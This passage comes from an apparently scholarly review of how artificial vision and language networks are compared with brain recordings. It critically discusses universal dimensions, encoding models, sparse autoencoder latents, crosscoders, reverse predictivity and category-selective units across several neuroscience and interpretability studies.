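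In all three groups, most components scored near zero on both measures, while a few scored high on both. Very few resembled the brain without also recurring in other networks. Chen and Bonner found the same pattern in each layer and each person, and when they replaced regression with one-to-one matching. Their untrained networks also shared some components, but these resembled the brain much less than those that trained networks shared.

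*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, 2024) varied the stimuli instead of selecting dimensions. It measured how closely models agreed in their representations of sentences and images, and separated the stimuli into sets with high and low agreement. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) describes the result as showing that models and human brains diverge on the same stimuli where models disagree most with each other. It also argues that the field still lacks a stable way to measure agreement on individual stimuli across many models.

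All three studies indicate that networks are most likely to share with brains what they also share with one another. The studies are not fully independent, since Bonner is an author of two, but their measures differ enough that one faulty method is unlikely to explain the agreement. Hosseini and colleagues also extend the finding to language. None of the studies identifies a particular feature in a particular brain area, because the results are averages over many dimensions, models or stimuli.

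### What selecting for recurrence leaves out

A dimension's universality had almost no relation to its importance within its own model. Mahner and colleagues measured importance by removing one dimension at a time from W and calculating how much less of the similarity matrix the rest could explain. The rank correlation between this drop and universality was 0.01 across all dimensions, and its median within models was 0.08.

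Keeping only the universal half of a model's dimensions would lose roughly as much of its similarity structure as keeping only the other half. The universal half would be easier to describe and more like a brain, but it would poorly summarize how the model distinguishes images. The dimensions that don't recur may matter just as much to someone who wants to understand or predict one particular model.

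A dimension can contribute to the similarity matrix without the network using it. Ablation could test whether the network uses it, but this method represents a dimension as a list of how strongly each image expresses it, so a researcher would first have to find which activity in the layer produces the dimension.

The method also misses some features. Mahner and colleagues note that a sum of 50 non-negative dimensions can't recover features stored in superposition, or features that represent a concept at several levels of abstraction. A model-specific dimension could therefore be a mixture of features that other models also have. They also couldn't measure the recurrence of features that distinguish members of a single category, such as one dog from another. When they tried with 12 photographs per category, the scores were almost the same as for shuffled images.

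Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to the human brain. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the finding about contribution, because Mahner and colleagues measured what is needed to reproduce the network's own similarities. A small set of dimensions can preserve a network's resemblance to the brain while leaving out much of what is needed to reproduce those similarities.

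Even for the brain, ten dimensions may be enough only because dimensions with more variance contribute more to the distances between stimuli that RSA compares, so a few strong ones can largely determine the score. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that information about natural scenes is spread over very many cortical dimensions, with variance that declines gradually across nearly four orders of magnitude. Aligning different people's responses showed that they share these dimensions, including many with little variance. A network could therefore match the brain's few strongest dimensions and score well on RSA, yet lack most of the dimensions that human brains share.

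## Reading language models with recordings of the human brain

In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) proposed using what neuroscientists know about areas of the human brain to interpret the layers of language models. They argued that tests of single linguistic properties miss high-level meaning, and that the brain is the only system we have that understands language.

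### Four language models and a chapter of Harry Potter

Toneva and Wehbe used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one word every half second. They also had magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of three readers. MEG measures the magnetic field that brain activity produces outside the head. Like EEG, it is fast but locates the source of the activity only roughly.

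Toneva and Wehbe gave the same words to four models of the time. ELMo is a recurrent network, which processes words one at a time and carries information forward. BERT and Transformer-XL are transformers, which combine information from different words using *attention*. The Universal Sentence Encoder averages a passage's words into a single list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers fitted an encoding model and tested whether they could use its predictions to identify the correct one of two 40-second stretches of held-out fMRI recordings. Chance accuracy was 50%.

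The interpretation of the results relies on an earlier experiment that divided the brain's language areas into two groups. One group responds to unrelated words as well as to sentences and paragraphs, while the other responds only when the words form sentences or paragraphs. A layer that predicts the second group's activity should therefore contain information about context.

In ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL, a middle layer's response to the last ten words predicted parts of both groups. Toneva and Wehbe concluded that these layers probably represent both the latest word and its context. The Universal Sentence Encoder's ten-word representation predicted much less of either group, perhaps because averaging combines words crudely and keeps no separate trace of the latest one. With more than 15 words of context, middle layers predicted brain activity best in every model with several layers.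 Only Transformer-XL, which was designed for long texts, kept improving as the context grew.

Toneva and Wehbe used brain recordings to interpret the model, which is rare in later work. This carries a risk that neuroscientists call *reverse inference*. A brain area that responds to long contexts may also have other functions, and a layer could predict its activity because of one of those. The researchers tried to limit the risk by using only areas with well-studied functions, or by checking that a known property of the text predicted the same part of the brain's response as the layer did. In the MEG data, for example, word length and ELMo's word representations predicted a shared part of the activity over visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared. They already expected ELMo to represent word length, so this was a test of the method.

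Even where the inference is sound, the label is coarse. Knowing that a layer contains long-range context does not identify any feature in it.

### Changing BERT to fit the brain better

Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the learned attention in one layer of BERT at a time with uniform attention, which gives every word in the context equal weight. They expected this to make the layer worse at predicting brain recordings. Most of the deep layers did get worse, but layers 1 to 6 improved for contexts of up to 25 words.

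They then asked whether the changes that improved the fit to the brain also improved BERT's grammar. The altered models had to choose the right form of a word in 13 kinds of sentence, such as "is" or "are" in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad". Toneva and Wehbe report that the altered models significantly beat the original on 8 of the 13 tests and equalled it on 4 more. But this takes the best altered model for each test. Comparing each one separately with the original, using the rounded accuracies they print, gives a more mixed result:

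| Layer with uniform attention | Tests with higher accuracy | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Uniform attention harmed brain prediction most in layer 11, and it also gave the worst grammar results there, as the hypothesis implies. Of the three early layers, though, only layer 6 improved on more grammar tests than it got worse on. In this experiment, then, a better fit to the brain did not reliably predict better grammar. The models are now of historical interest, but few later studies have checked whether what brain recordings reveal about a model predicts how it behaves.

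### One black box against another

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, describe a common criticism that this kind of research relates one black box to another. A regression can predict a voxel's activity from thousands of numbers in a language model without showing what the voxel responds to or what the numbers represent. Toneva and Wehbe could partly avoid this problem because they already knew something about the brain areas, but researchers know little about most voxels.

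In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) argue that regression weights can't show which parts of a language model matter to each voxel when the model stores more features than it has dimensions, because different combinations of features then give identical predictions.

For example, suppose a model represents words in two dimensions and stores three concepts (time, space and number) as directions 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so the time direction is the negative of the sum of the other two. If a voxel's weights point along the time direction, one researcher could report that time excites the voxel, and another that space and number suppress it. No text could distinguish the two descriptions, because the regression predicts the same response under both.

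Zeng and Gallant solve this by rewriting the model's word representations as sparse sums of learned "concept atoms", with no negative strengths. In the example, a word about time has the code (1, 0, 0). The codes (0, −1, −1) and (2, 1, 1) describe the same point, but the first contains negative numbers and the second uses more atoms than necessary. Once each concept has its own column, the two descriptions of the voxel differ, because a voxel that time excites responds to the word, while a voxel that space and number suppress does not.

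Their sparse model predicted fMRI responses to stories as well as conventional dense models did, and they used it to interpret the brain by separating overlapping maps of time, space and number. As evidence about the model, the equal accuracy shows only that the sparse code keeps the information the regression uses. Many other sets of directions could keep it too, as in the example of the two systems that differ by a rotation, so the result doesn't establish that these atoms are the model's own features.

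*Back to the Feature* reports a related problem in recordings from electrodes placed directly on the brain. When the dimensions of a dense language model were used to predict the recordings, much the same dimensions mattered for different brain regions. After a sparse autoencoder separated the model's features, predictions for different regions depended on different features. The paper attributes the apparent uniformity to polysemantic dimensions, which is also a reason not to treat a model's raw dimensions as features.

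Another reply to the black-box objection is to replace the model's internal activity with its answers to questions about the text. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* has language models answer 606 yes-or-no questions about every ten-word passage in 20 hours of stories, and uses the answers as the columns of the regression. With just 35 of the questions, the regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.097 with held-out fMRI from three people, 13.9% higher than with a much larger set of word features. These columns are readable by design, but they record a language model's answers about a text, so they are not evidence about the model's internal features.

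### Sparse features and 200 sentences

Lepori and colleagues used features from inside the model. Their brain data came from an earlier experiment in which eight people each heard 200 sentences three times in a 7-tesla scanner. Its strong magnet allows finer measurements than the usual 3-tesla machines. They kept only voxels in the left hemisphere that responded reliably across the repeats.

They passed the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and used a sparse autoencoder to convert the 2,304-dimensional activity of layer 12 into latents. They averaged each latent over each sentence, then added *surprisal*, the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the words, which is a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process. Including surprisal as a separate variable let them test whether the latents predicted anything beyond difficulty.

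Most of the results come from a *Matryoshka* autoencoder, which has 32,768 latents in five nested sets. During training, the first 128 latents alone have to produce a rough reconstruction of the layer. Each larger set reduces the error left by the smaller ones. This encourages the early latents to capture general information and the later ones to fill in details.

There were far more latents than sentences, so ordinary regression could fit any voxel perfectly in many ways. Lepori and colleagues used *lasso*, a form of regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero, to choose a few latents for each voxel, 18 on average. They then fitted a new regression to each voxel using those latents and surprisal, and tested it on held-out sentences.

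Lepori and colleagues first tried the method on voxels that researchers already partly understood. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found two main patterns in how voxels respond to sentences, one related to difficulty and the other to whether a sentence is abstract or concrete. They took the 20 voxels at each end of each pattern in every person. Adding latents to surprisal did not significantly improve predictions for the voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but latents did improve predictions for the abstract and concrete voxels.

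The latents also fitted what was already known. The researchers labelled each latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A latent for descriptions of places and scenes lowered the predicted response in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, and one for emotions and relationships raised it in 144. These counts are weaker evidence than 160 separate confirmations would be, because the researchers had chosen those voxels for responding similarly to the same sentences, and regressions on similar responses tend to choose the same latents.

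The choice of latents for a single voxel was much less stable. Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two halves and analyzed each half separately. Of the latents selected in either half, on average only 24% were selected in both for an abstract voxel, and 19% for a concrete one. At 24%, two lists of 18 latents would share about seven. How often each latent was selected across all the voxels was far more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.86 between the halves. The method therefore describes groups of voxels better than individual ones.

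Researchers again use the model to interpret the brain, because the latents already have labels and the voxels don't. For language, the Matryoshka latents predicted the brain only as well as the raw activity did, and those of a more standard autoencoder did slightly worse. Longon and colleagues found that latents predicted the brain better than raw activity for images, and given superposition in the model, one might have expected the same for language.

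In the brain regressions for the language areas, lasso chose similar numbers of Matryoshka latents and raw dimensions. If the latents were the axes that the brain shares with the model, one might expect a few latents to replace many raw dimensions. The comparison is only suggestive, because lasso had many more latents than dimensions to choose from, but it gives no reason to think that the autoencoder's axes match the brain better than the model's original ones.

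### Voxels tuned to people

Lepori and colleagues then examined "ghost" voxels, which responded reliably to sentences but followed neither of the two known patterns. The model predicted most of them poorly. To look for groups among 160 of these voxels, the researchers took the latents selected for one voxel, kept the sign of each weight and tested how well the same latents predicted every other voxel. They found a group of 32 voxels that shared ten latents. These voxels responded more strongly to sentences about relationships and emotions, sentences about people doing things, and possessive pronouns.

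The researchers then searched for the same profile in 1,490 other ghost voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere. The ten latents predicted 275 of them well. Many of these were in the left temporoparietal junction, an area that other researchers have linked to thinking about what people believe or want. In the five people with enough matching voxels, 143 of the 178 voxels that shared at least seven of the ten signs (80%) were inside a standard map of that area, compared with 20 of the 86 voxels (23%) that the latents predicted well but with different signs.

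The voxels identified using the latents gather in an area associated with social thought, which gives some support to the latents' labels. This would be a strange coincidence if the latents had nothing to do with people, because Lepori and colleagues did not use location to choose either the latents or the voxels. The evidence supports a profile of ten latents rather than any single one, and three of the eight people did not clearly show the pattern. The researchers also had no separate test to find each person's social areas, so they don't claim that these voxels are involved in reasoning about other minds.

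Another pair of latents, 44 and 71, shows how a good prediction can mislead about the model. They were among the latents most often selected across the language areas. Both are active on the first token of a text, whatever the text says, so their average over a sentence falls as the number of tokens rises. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a higher token count meant more words were rare enough for Gemma to split into pieces. Rare words are harder for the brain to process, so the averaged latents predict its response. Inside Gemma, however, they mark the start of the text. The researchers' averaging turned them into a measure of word rarity, so anyone who used the brain area to label them would label them incorrectly.

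### General features predict the brain best

Lepori and colleagues used the Matryoshka autoencoder to test which kinds of latents predict brain responses. In the language areas, lasso selected heavily from the first 128 latents, although they make up only 0.4% of the dictionary. Those 128 predicted the responses better than the remaining 32,000-plus latents combined.

We can learn more about the model from this finding than from the voxel labels. The first 128 latents are the ones that best reconstruct Gemma's activity on their own, and they were trained without brain data. So what the language areas share with Gemma is concentrated in the features that account for much of Gemma's activity. Lepori and colleagues point out that this was not inevitable, since the detailed latents clearly improve the reconstruction and could also have helped predict brain activity.

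The measurements may exaggerate the difference, though. A voxel pools so many neurons that it could hide a response to something very specific. Dictionary size also matters. With five-fold testing, lasso chooses latents using 160 sentences. About 10,800 of the more detailed latents were active on at least one of the 200 sentences. If that many independent latents were unrelated to a voxel, the best of them would still correlate with it at about 0.3 by chance, compared with about 0.2 for the 122 active latents in the first set. Lasso is therefore more likely to pick detailed latents that correlate with the voxel only by chance, which makes its predictions for new sentences worse.

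Chance selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the general latents also did best on a separate dataset of averaged brain responses to nine spoken stories, each about five minutes long. But all the Matryoshka results depend on a single trained dictionary. Autoencoders trained with different seeds often learn different latents, so the general latents that predict brain responses might not form again in another dictionary. If general latents do recur more often than detailed ones, a latent's ability to predict brain responses might be a sign that it is reproducible, which would help researchers choose which latents to trust.

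### Comparing latents with a map of the cortex

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, began by asking why the middle layers of language models predict brain activity best. Researchers have repeatedly found this since Toneva and Wehbe, but they disagree about the reason. The middle layers might make the most brain-like predictions about upcoming words, contain the most information about meaning, or merely have a geometry that suits linear regression.

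Guo and colleagues trained autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 labeled each latent as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other. Two graduate students checked 500 latents per layer and disagreed with about 14% of the labels. The researchers then used each type of latent to predict fMRI recordings from eight people who had listened to 27 stories, about six hours per person.

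Semantic latents alone reached a correlation of 0.285, which Guo and colleagues report as 94% of peak performance. There were about 6,700 of them, and their number alone might have explained this result, so the researchers compared them with random sets of the same size. They also compared them with random sets matched for total variance in activity, in case the semantic latents were simply more active. The semantic latents predicted the brain recordings substantially better than the variance-matched sets did.

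These baselines make it unlikely that the number or strength of the latents explains the result, but they are less helpful for deciding whether meaning does. If the random sets included latents that GPT-4 could not interpret, some of the advantage may come from using latents that the autoencoder had separated cleanly, whatever their subject.

The second part of the study is closer to a test of the labels. Guo and colleagues divided the semantic latents into five groups: concrete things and living beings, events, emotion, social and mental life, and places. Before looking at the results, they used published brain studies to predict which of five brain regions each group should match. For instance, they predicted that latents for places would match the angular gyrus and the posterior temporal lobe, and that latents for emotion would match the anterior temporal lobe and part of the prefrontal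 cortex. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72.

The latents describe what each brain region represents, and the existing map of the cortex can be used to check labels that GPT-4 produced without any brain data. If GPT-4 had sorted the latents badly, the groups should not have matched the predicted regions so well. This match supports the labels of whole groups, but the groups would still match if many of their latents were mislabelled.

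The sources for the map are also less independent than Guo and colleagues suggest. They drew their predictions from three research programmes, which they call independent, and counted a region as a predicted match if at least two of the three agreed. But Alexander Huth and Jack Gallant co-wrote the studies behind two of the three, and one of those studies tested whether the same kind of map appears in reading and in listening. A region could therefore count as a predicted match because these two programmes agreed, even without support from the third.

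Guo and colleagues also replaced groups of latents with their average values and measured how much worse the activity then predicted the brain recordings. This can show which latents the brain prediction depends on, but not which ones the language model needs to predict text. Toneva and Wehbe's grammar tests did measure the model's own behaviour, though their results were mixed.

### Shared, brain-specific and model-specific features

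In the studies with sparse latents, researchers extracted features from a language model and then looked for them in the brain, so they could not find features that only the brain represents. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features between the Human Brain* (2026) instead uses a crosscoder to learn a single dictionary of features from both a language model's activity and fMRI recordings of people listening to natural speech. It classifies each feature as shared, brain-specific or model-specific by how much the feature contributes to predicting each system.

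Language about the body, family and action tended to be brain-specific, and colloquial expressions tended to be model-specific. A shared feature is close to what the original proposal was meant to find, since it recurs in a brain and comes with example texts that suggest its meaning. But this doesn't establish whether the language model uses the feature.

Labels that call a feature specific to one system need more caution. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* showed that, in chat models, a crosscoder's training penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model, for example because it is weak in the other. Weak signals are much more common when one of the systems is a brain. Colloquial expressions are often only a few words long, and fMRI blurs activity over several seconds, so a feature for such expressions could look specific to the language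 model because the scanner missed it in the brain.

A brain-specific label is also hard to take literally, because language models can write fluently about families and so must represent something about them. Lepori and colleagues found latents for people and relationships in Gemma that helped to predict voxel responses. The label more plausibly means that the model's activity doesn't predict part of the brain's response to such language. That part might be a feature the model lacks, a feature the model has at a different strength, or something that accompanies the topic, such as a listener's emotional reaction.

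Training the same crosscoder on recordings from two people who heard the same stories could show roughly how often noise produces these labels. Some of the features labeled specific to one person would reflect real differences between the two, so the total would be a rough upper limit on the number that noise alone creates. If language about families were labeled specific to one person as often as it is labeled specific to the brain, the original result would be little evidence of what the language model lacks.

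## Predicting the units of vision models from brain activity

Most of the language studies used a model's features to explain what voxels respond to. Vision researchers have a better chance of using brain activity to explain a model's units, because neuroscientists know more about what particular visual areas do and can record from them directly in monkeys. Several groups have therefore used brain activity to separate the units that have a counterpart in the brain from those that don't.

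### The best unit for each recording site

*Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons* (Arend, Han and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt. It used recordings from macaques that had viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects. The recordings came from 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a later stage. For each site, the researchers searched all of a network's units for the one whose responses correlated best with the site's. They did this for 14 image classifiers and scored each by its median correlation across sites.

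The best network overall scored 0.62 in V4 and 0.43 in IT. V4 sites tended to match earlier layers than IT sites did, and more accurate classifiers usually scored higher. Arend and colleagues chose each site's matching unit and scored it on the same images, which favours large networks. But chance can't explain correlations this high, because with 2,560 images, the best of a million unrelated units would typically correlate with a site at only about 0.1.

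Besides measuring correlation, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read an object's category from the units matched to IT, then applied it to the monkeys' recordings without retraining. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So the matched units carry some category information in the same form as the recorded sites, each of which picks up one to three neurons.

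This search matches every site to a unit but leaves most of the network's units unmatched. Arend and colleagues mention that it can identify units with no support in the neural data, but they don't pursue this.

### Which layer and channels each voxel selects

Yang, Gee and Shi (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, used fMRI to interpret vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches, and each layer holds one list of numbers for every patch and another for the whole image. A position in these lists is a *channel*. For each voxel, Yang and colleagues fitted an encoding model that selects a location in the image, a mixture of layers, a balance between local and global information, and a weight for each channel:

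response of voxel i = wᵢ · Σₗ ωᵢₗ [(1 − αᵢ) localᵢₗ + αᵢ globalₗ] + bᵢ

Here localᵢₗ is layer l's list of numbers at the voxel's chosen location, and globalₗ is the layer's list for the whole image. The layer weights ωᵢₗ sum to 1, αᵢ sets the balance between local and global, wᵢ contains the channel weights, and bᵢ is a constant. Channels with the same number represent different things in different layers, so a learned transformation first converts every layer's channels into a shared set.

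The recordings came from three people who had viewed thousands of photographs, but even this is little data for fitting so many values per voxel. Yang and colleagues therefore added a smoothness constraint. The model computes a voxel's location, layer and scale from its position in the brain, so that neighbouring voxels get similar values. With the constraint, the weights concentrated on fewer layers and the maps became clearer. Some of that clarity comes from the constraint, so a smooth map is weak evidence that a layer corresponds to a continuous stretch of cortex.

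To compare models, the researchers measured whether later visual areas select later layers. They assigned ideal depths from 0 to 1 to four stages of the visual system, from V1, the first cortical stage, to the extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds to bodies. They then plotted the depths that voxels selected against these ideal depths and fitted a line, whose slope is the *hierarchy slope*. It would be 1 if the selected depths matched the ideal ones exactly.

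| Model | What it learned to do | Slope, base size | Slope, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | Learn without labels | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet classifier | Name the object | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| MoCo v3 | Recognise altered copies of an image | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| SAM | Outline objects | 0.15 | 0.08 |

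Encoding scores alone would have hidden most of these differences. The largest CLIP and the largest MAE each explained about 13% of the variance in the voxels' responses, yet their slopes were 0.53 and 0.20, respectively. Yang and colleagues conclude that only CLIP becomes more brain-like in its organisation as it grows. But the larger CLIP learned from about seven times as many images, so its size may not be the reason.

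They also claim that networks organised like the brain forget less when developers retrain them on a small dataset. They retrained four models on skin-cancer and satellite images and measured how much worse each became at predicting brain activity. CLIP and MAE declined the least. But DINOv2 had the second-highest slope of the four and declined the most, so the evidence linking hierarchy to forgetting is weak. A drop in brain prediction is also an indirect measure of forgetting, which usually means getting worse at the original task.

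Yang and colleagues interpreted the channels using what neuroscientists know about the brain areas that select them. When they grouped voxels by channel weights, the groups largely matched known areas. Channels selected by V1 picked out edges in images, and those selected by the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds strongly to faces, picked out faces. In DINOv2, the face channels also responded to the faces of fish, which one would not guess from the area's name alone.

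However, an area may not respond specifically to the category it is named for. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained to predict the responses of such areas. When the researchers removed an area's preferred category from the training images, the networks mostly still developed a preference for it. The areas may therefore respond to some general structure that faces or words have, and a channel labelled "face" may do the same. The labels also don't identify single units, because they apply to the shared channels, which can mix many of the network's original ones. If a channel has little weight for every voxel, this method reveals almost nothing about it.

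### Prediction in both directions

Muzellec and Kar's *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, examines the units that encoding models can ignore. Muzellec and Kar recorded from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The 1,320 main images were natural or realistic synthetic pictures of ten objects, including a bear, a car and a face, against various backgrounds (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. The monkeys learned to tell apart every pair of objects, for a total of 45 tasks.

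*Forward prediction*, the usual encoding model, predicts the recorded sites from the network's units. *Reverse prediction* predicts each unit from the recorded sites. Suppose a model has four uncorrelated, equally variable features, each in its own unit, and the brain represents only the first two. The units then predict every site perfectly, so the forward score is 100%. The sites predict two units perfectly and the other two not at all, so the reverse score is 50%. The two extra units don't affect the forward score because the regression gives them a weight of zero.

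Muzellec and Kar found this kind of asymmetry in real models. Models that explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units whose responses could not be predicted from the neurons' activity. Predicting one monkey's neurons from the other's worked about equally well in both directions. Kar concludes that current models solve visual tasks partly with internal strategies that the brain may not use.

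In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) used an older set of IT recordings to predict the units of a ResNet-50 trained without labels. Muzellec and Kar had found an especially large asymmetry in this type of model. The recordings explained only 12% of the variance in the network's units on average.

Reverse scores for individual units depend on the model's axes. If each unit in the example were an equal mixture of all four features, every unit would score 50%. The average would be unchanged, but no unit would stand out as shared or foreign. A wide spread of scores is therefore some evidence that the model's axes line up with the boundary between what it shares with the brain and what it doesn't. Because scores depend on the axes, a polysemantic unit with one shared and one foreign feature will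 also look half shared. Predicting sparse autoencoder latents instead of units might separate the two features, provided the latents were reproducible.

### What an unpredictable unit shows

*Reverse Predictivity* attributes units that brain activity can't predict to "biologically inaccessible dimensions", but a unit can be unpredictable even if the brain represents its feature. The electrodes might have missed the neurons that represent it, or the data might have too few recording sites, too few images or too much noise to predict the unit.

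The comparison between monkeys is most useful for testing whether the recordings have too few sites or too much noise. If they did, one monkey's sites should also predict the other's badly. The scores between monkeys must therefore be high as well as equal, since equal scores could both be low. A more direct check is to leave out some of the sites and see how the reverse scores change. If the scores are still rising when all the sites are included, there are too few sites.

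The number of sites matters more when a model has many dimensions. If a layer's activity varied equally along 1,000 independent directions, linear regression from 288 sites could explain at most 29% of its variance, even if every site were noiseless and responded only to the model's features. But if the same sites predict another monkey's neurons well, most of the variance in typical IT responses must lie in far fewer dimensions. The model's extra dimensions would then be a real difference from typical IT neurons, although some IT neurons could still represent them.

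Rare neurons are harder to rule out. If one IT neuron in a hundred represented a feature, and each site sampled one neuron at random, 288 sites would miss the feature about 6% of the time. If only one neuron in a thousand represented it, they would miss it 75% of the time. Real electrodes record from small patches of cortex rather than at random, and neighbouring neurons often have similar preferences, so the electrodes could miss a whole cluster. Comparing two monkeys wouldn't reveal the gap if the electrodes missed the same cluster in both.

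The feature could also be represented outside IT. Arend and colleagues found better matches for V4 sites than for IT sites, and Yang and colleagues mapped different brain areas to different layers. A unit for fine texture might be unpredictable from IT but easy to predict from V4 or V1. Recordings from those areas would test this. Until then, "not predictable from the recorded IT sites" is a safer description than "inaccessible to the brain".

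A shortage of images is unlikely to cause the asymmetry by itself. A layer has far more units than there are recording sites, so forward prediction usually fits many more weights and should be harmed more by too few images. The choice of images is a bigger concern. None of the ten objects is a fish, so a unit that detects fish would have little to respond to, and its small fluctuations might be unpredictable even if monkeys have neurons for fish. The 300 altered images don't help, because they show the same ten objects in different styles. The macaque recordings that Mahner and colleagues used to test universal dimensions cover far more categories and have about as many reliable sites (157 in one monkey and 141 in the other), so they would suit a broader test.

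Finally, a linear regression can miss a unit that depends nonlinearly on the neurons. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) uses prediction between animals as the standard for choosing how flexible the mapping should be.

### How training changes the reverse score

Muzellec and Kar report that a model's dimensionality, its training objective and its robustness to adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool a network) influence reverse prediction. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), increasing a model's capacity or optimising it for a single task improved forward prediction but made reverse prediction worse. Researchers who choose models by forward scores alone may therefore select models with more features that the recorded neurons lack.

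Kostousov and colleagues changed the dimensionality on purpose. They added a training penalty that made the variance in one layer of their ResNet-50 fall more steeply from each principal component to the next. They then measured the layer's *effective dimensionality*,

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the share of variance along component i. Ten equal shares give an effective dimensionality of 10. If one component has 91% of the variance and nine others have 1% each, it is only about 1.2.

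As the variance became more concentrated, effective dimensionality fell and the average reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. The loss in forward prediction appears substantial, although Kostousov and colleagues describe it as modest. Their combined score, 2FR/(F + R), where F is the forward score and R is the reverse score, rose from about 20% to 31%. If these figures all describe the same models, the forward score must have fallen from at least 45% to about 33%.

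The training used no neural data, and a network with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from any given set of neurons, so the higher reverse score doesn't show that the network became more like a brain. In the extreme case where every unit only distinguished animals from vehicles, IT could predict all the units well, but the network would be a poor model of IT. The combined score also kept rising after the variance fell off more steeply than it does in earlier recordings from visual cortex, so resemblance to cortex alone can't explain the rise. The experiment covers only one layer of one kind of network, but it shows why a reverse score should be interpreted together with a forward score.

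Forward scores can also miss differences between models. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version, which predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to design images meant to raise or lower a site's activity by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey. The two models' images differed greatly in how well they controlled the neurons' activity.

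### Common and unique units

Muzellec and Kar call units that IT predicts well *common* and those it predicts poorly *unique*. They report that common units are more relevant to behaviour. Their 2025 conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, compares the most and least predictable tenths of units in AlexNet, Inception-v3, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The top tenth more accurately predicted how well 80 people and the macaques told the objects apart. These units also had higher CKA scores, which is unsurprising because they were chosen for how well the neural recordings predict them.

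The behavioural result is more informative, because the researchers didn't use behaviour to choose the units. But it has a simpler explanation than a shared visual strategy. IT responds strongly to differences between objects, so it should be good at predicting units that distinguish the ten objects, and those units should also be good at predicting performance at telling the objects apart. A unit that tracks the background would be hard to predict from IT and of little use for predicting performance. Comparing common and unique units that carry equal information about the objects would show whether being shared with IT makes a unit any better at predicting behaviour.

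The abstract also reports that monkey neurons predict human behaviour better if their responses can be predicted well from other monkeys' neurons. This fits the idea that different species share a visual strategy, but it would also happen if those neurons carried more information about the objects.

These tests use behaviour from people and monkeys, so the results don't establish which units the network itself relies on. Ablating common units in one copy of a network and the same number of unique units in another copy would test that. It would also help to know whether unique units recur in other networks or arise by chance in one training run.

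### Units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes

A quicker way to match units with brain areas is to find the units that respond most strongly to faces and treat them as the network's version of the FFA. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) tested this in 35 trained vision models. To count as face-selective, a unit had to respond much more strongly to faces than to each of five other kinds of image. All the trained models had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, but none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion for all three.

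Dipani and Ratan Murty then compared responses to 515 photographs that eight people had viewed in a scanner. The FFA, the EBA and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which is selective for scenes, each responded almost identically from person to person, with typical noise-corrected correlations of 0.98 to 1.01. (The correction can push a value slightly above 1.) The correlations for the best model's selective units were 0.25 to 0.32 lower. A model's units often resembled the target area less than a human area with a different preference did. For example, face-selective units could resemble the FFA less than the EBA does.

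The researchers also checked whether they had chosen the wrong units. They found the unit that correlated best with each voxel, much as Arend and colleagues had done with electrode sites, but they chose the units using 485 photographs and tested them on the other 515. The gap was still 0.22 to 0.26, so even these units didn't reproduce an area's responses as well as another person's brain does.

The models' face-selective units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces relative to the brain. Their body-selective units were more sensitive than the EBA to whether limbs were visible. The PPA responded much less to scenes that contained people, and this effect was weaker in the models. Dipani and Ratan Murty noticed these patterns in one person and one model, then confirmed them with new images in seven other people and ten models. Testing the same network with two sets of images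 also identified quite different "face-selective" units, so the label depends partly on which faces a researcher uses.

Category-selective units were also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the brain areas. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that an encoding model's predictions hardly changed when they removed these units, but became much worse when they kept only these units.

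The removal result shows that other units carry enough of the same information to replace the selective ones. It doesn't show that the selective units lack this information, because regression can shift its weights to any correlated unit, including one that just missed the threshold for selectivity. Keeping only the selective units also leaves the regression with fewer predictors, which could lower its accuracy whatever those units represent. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer predictors.

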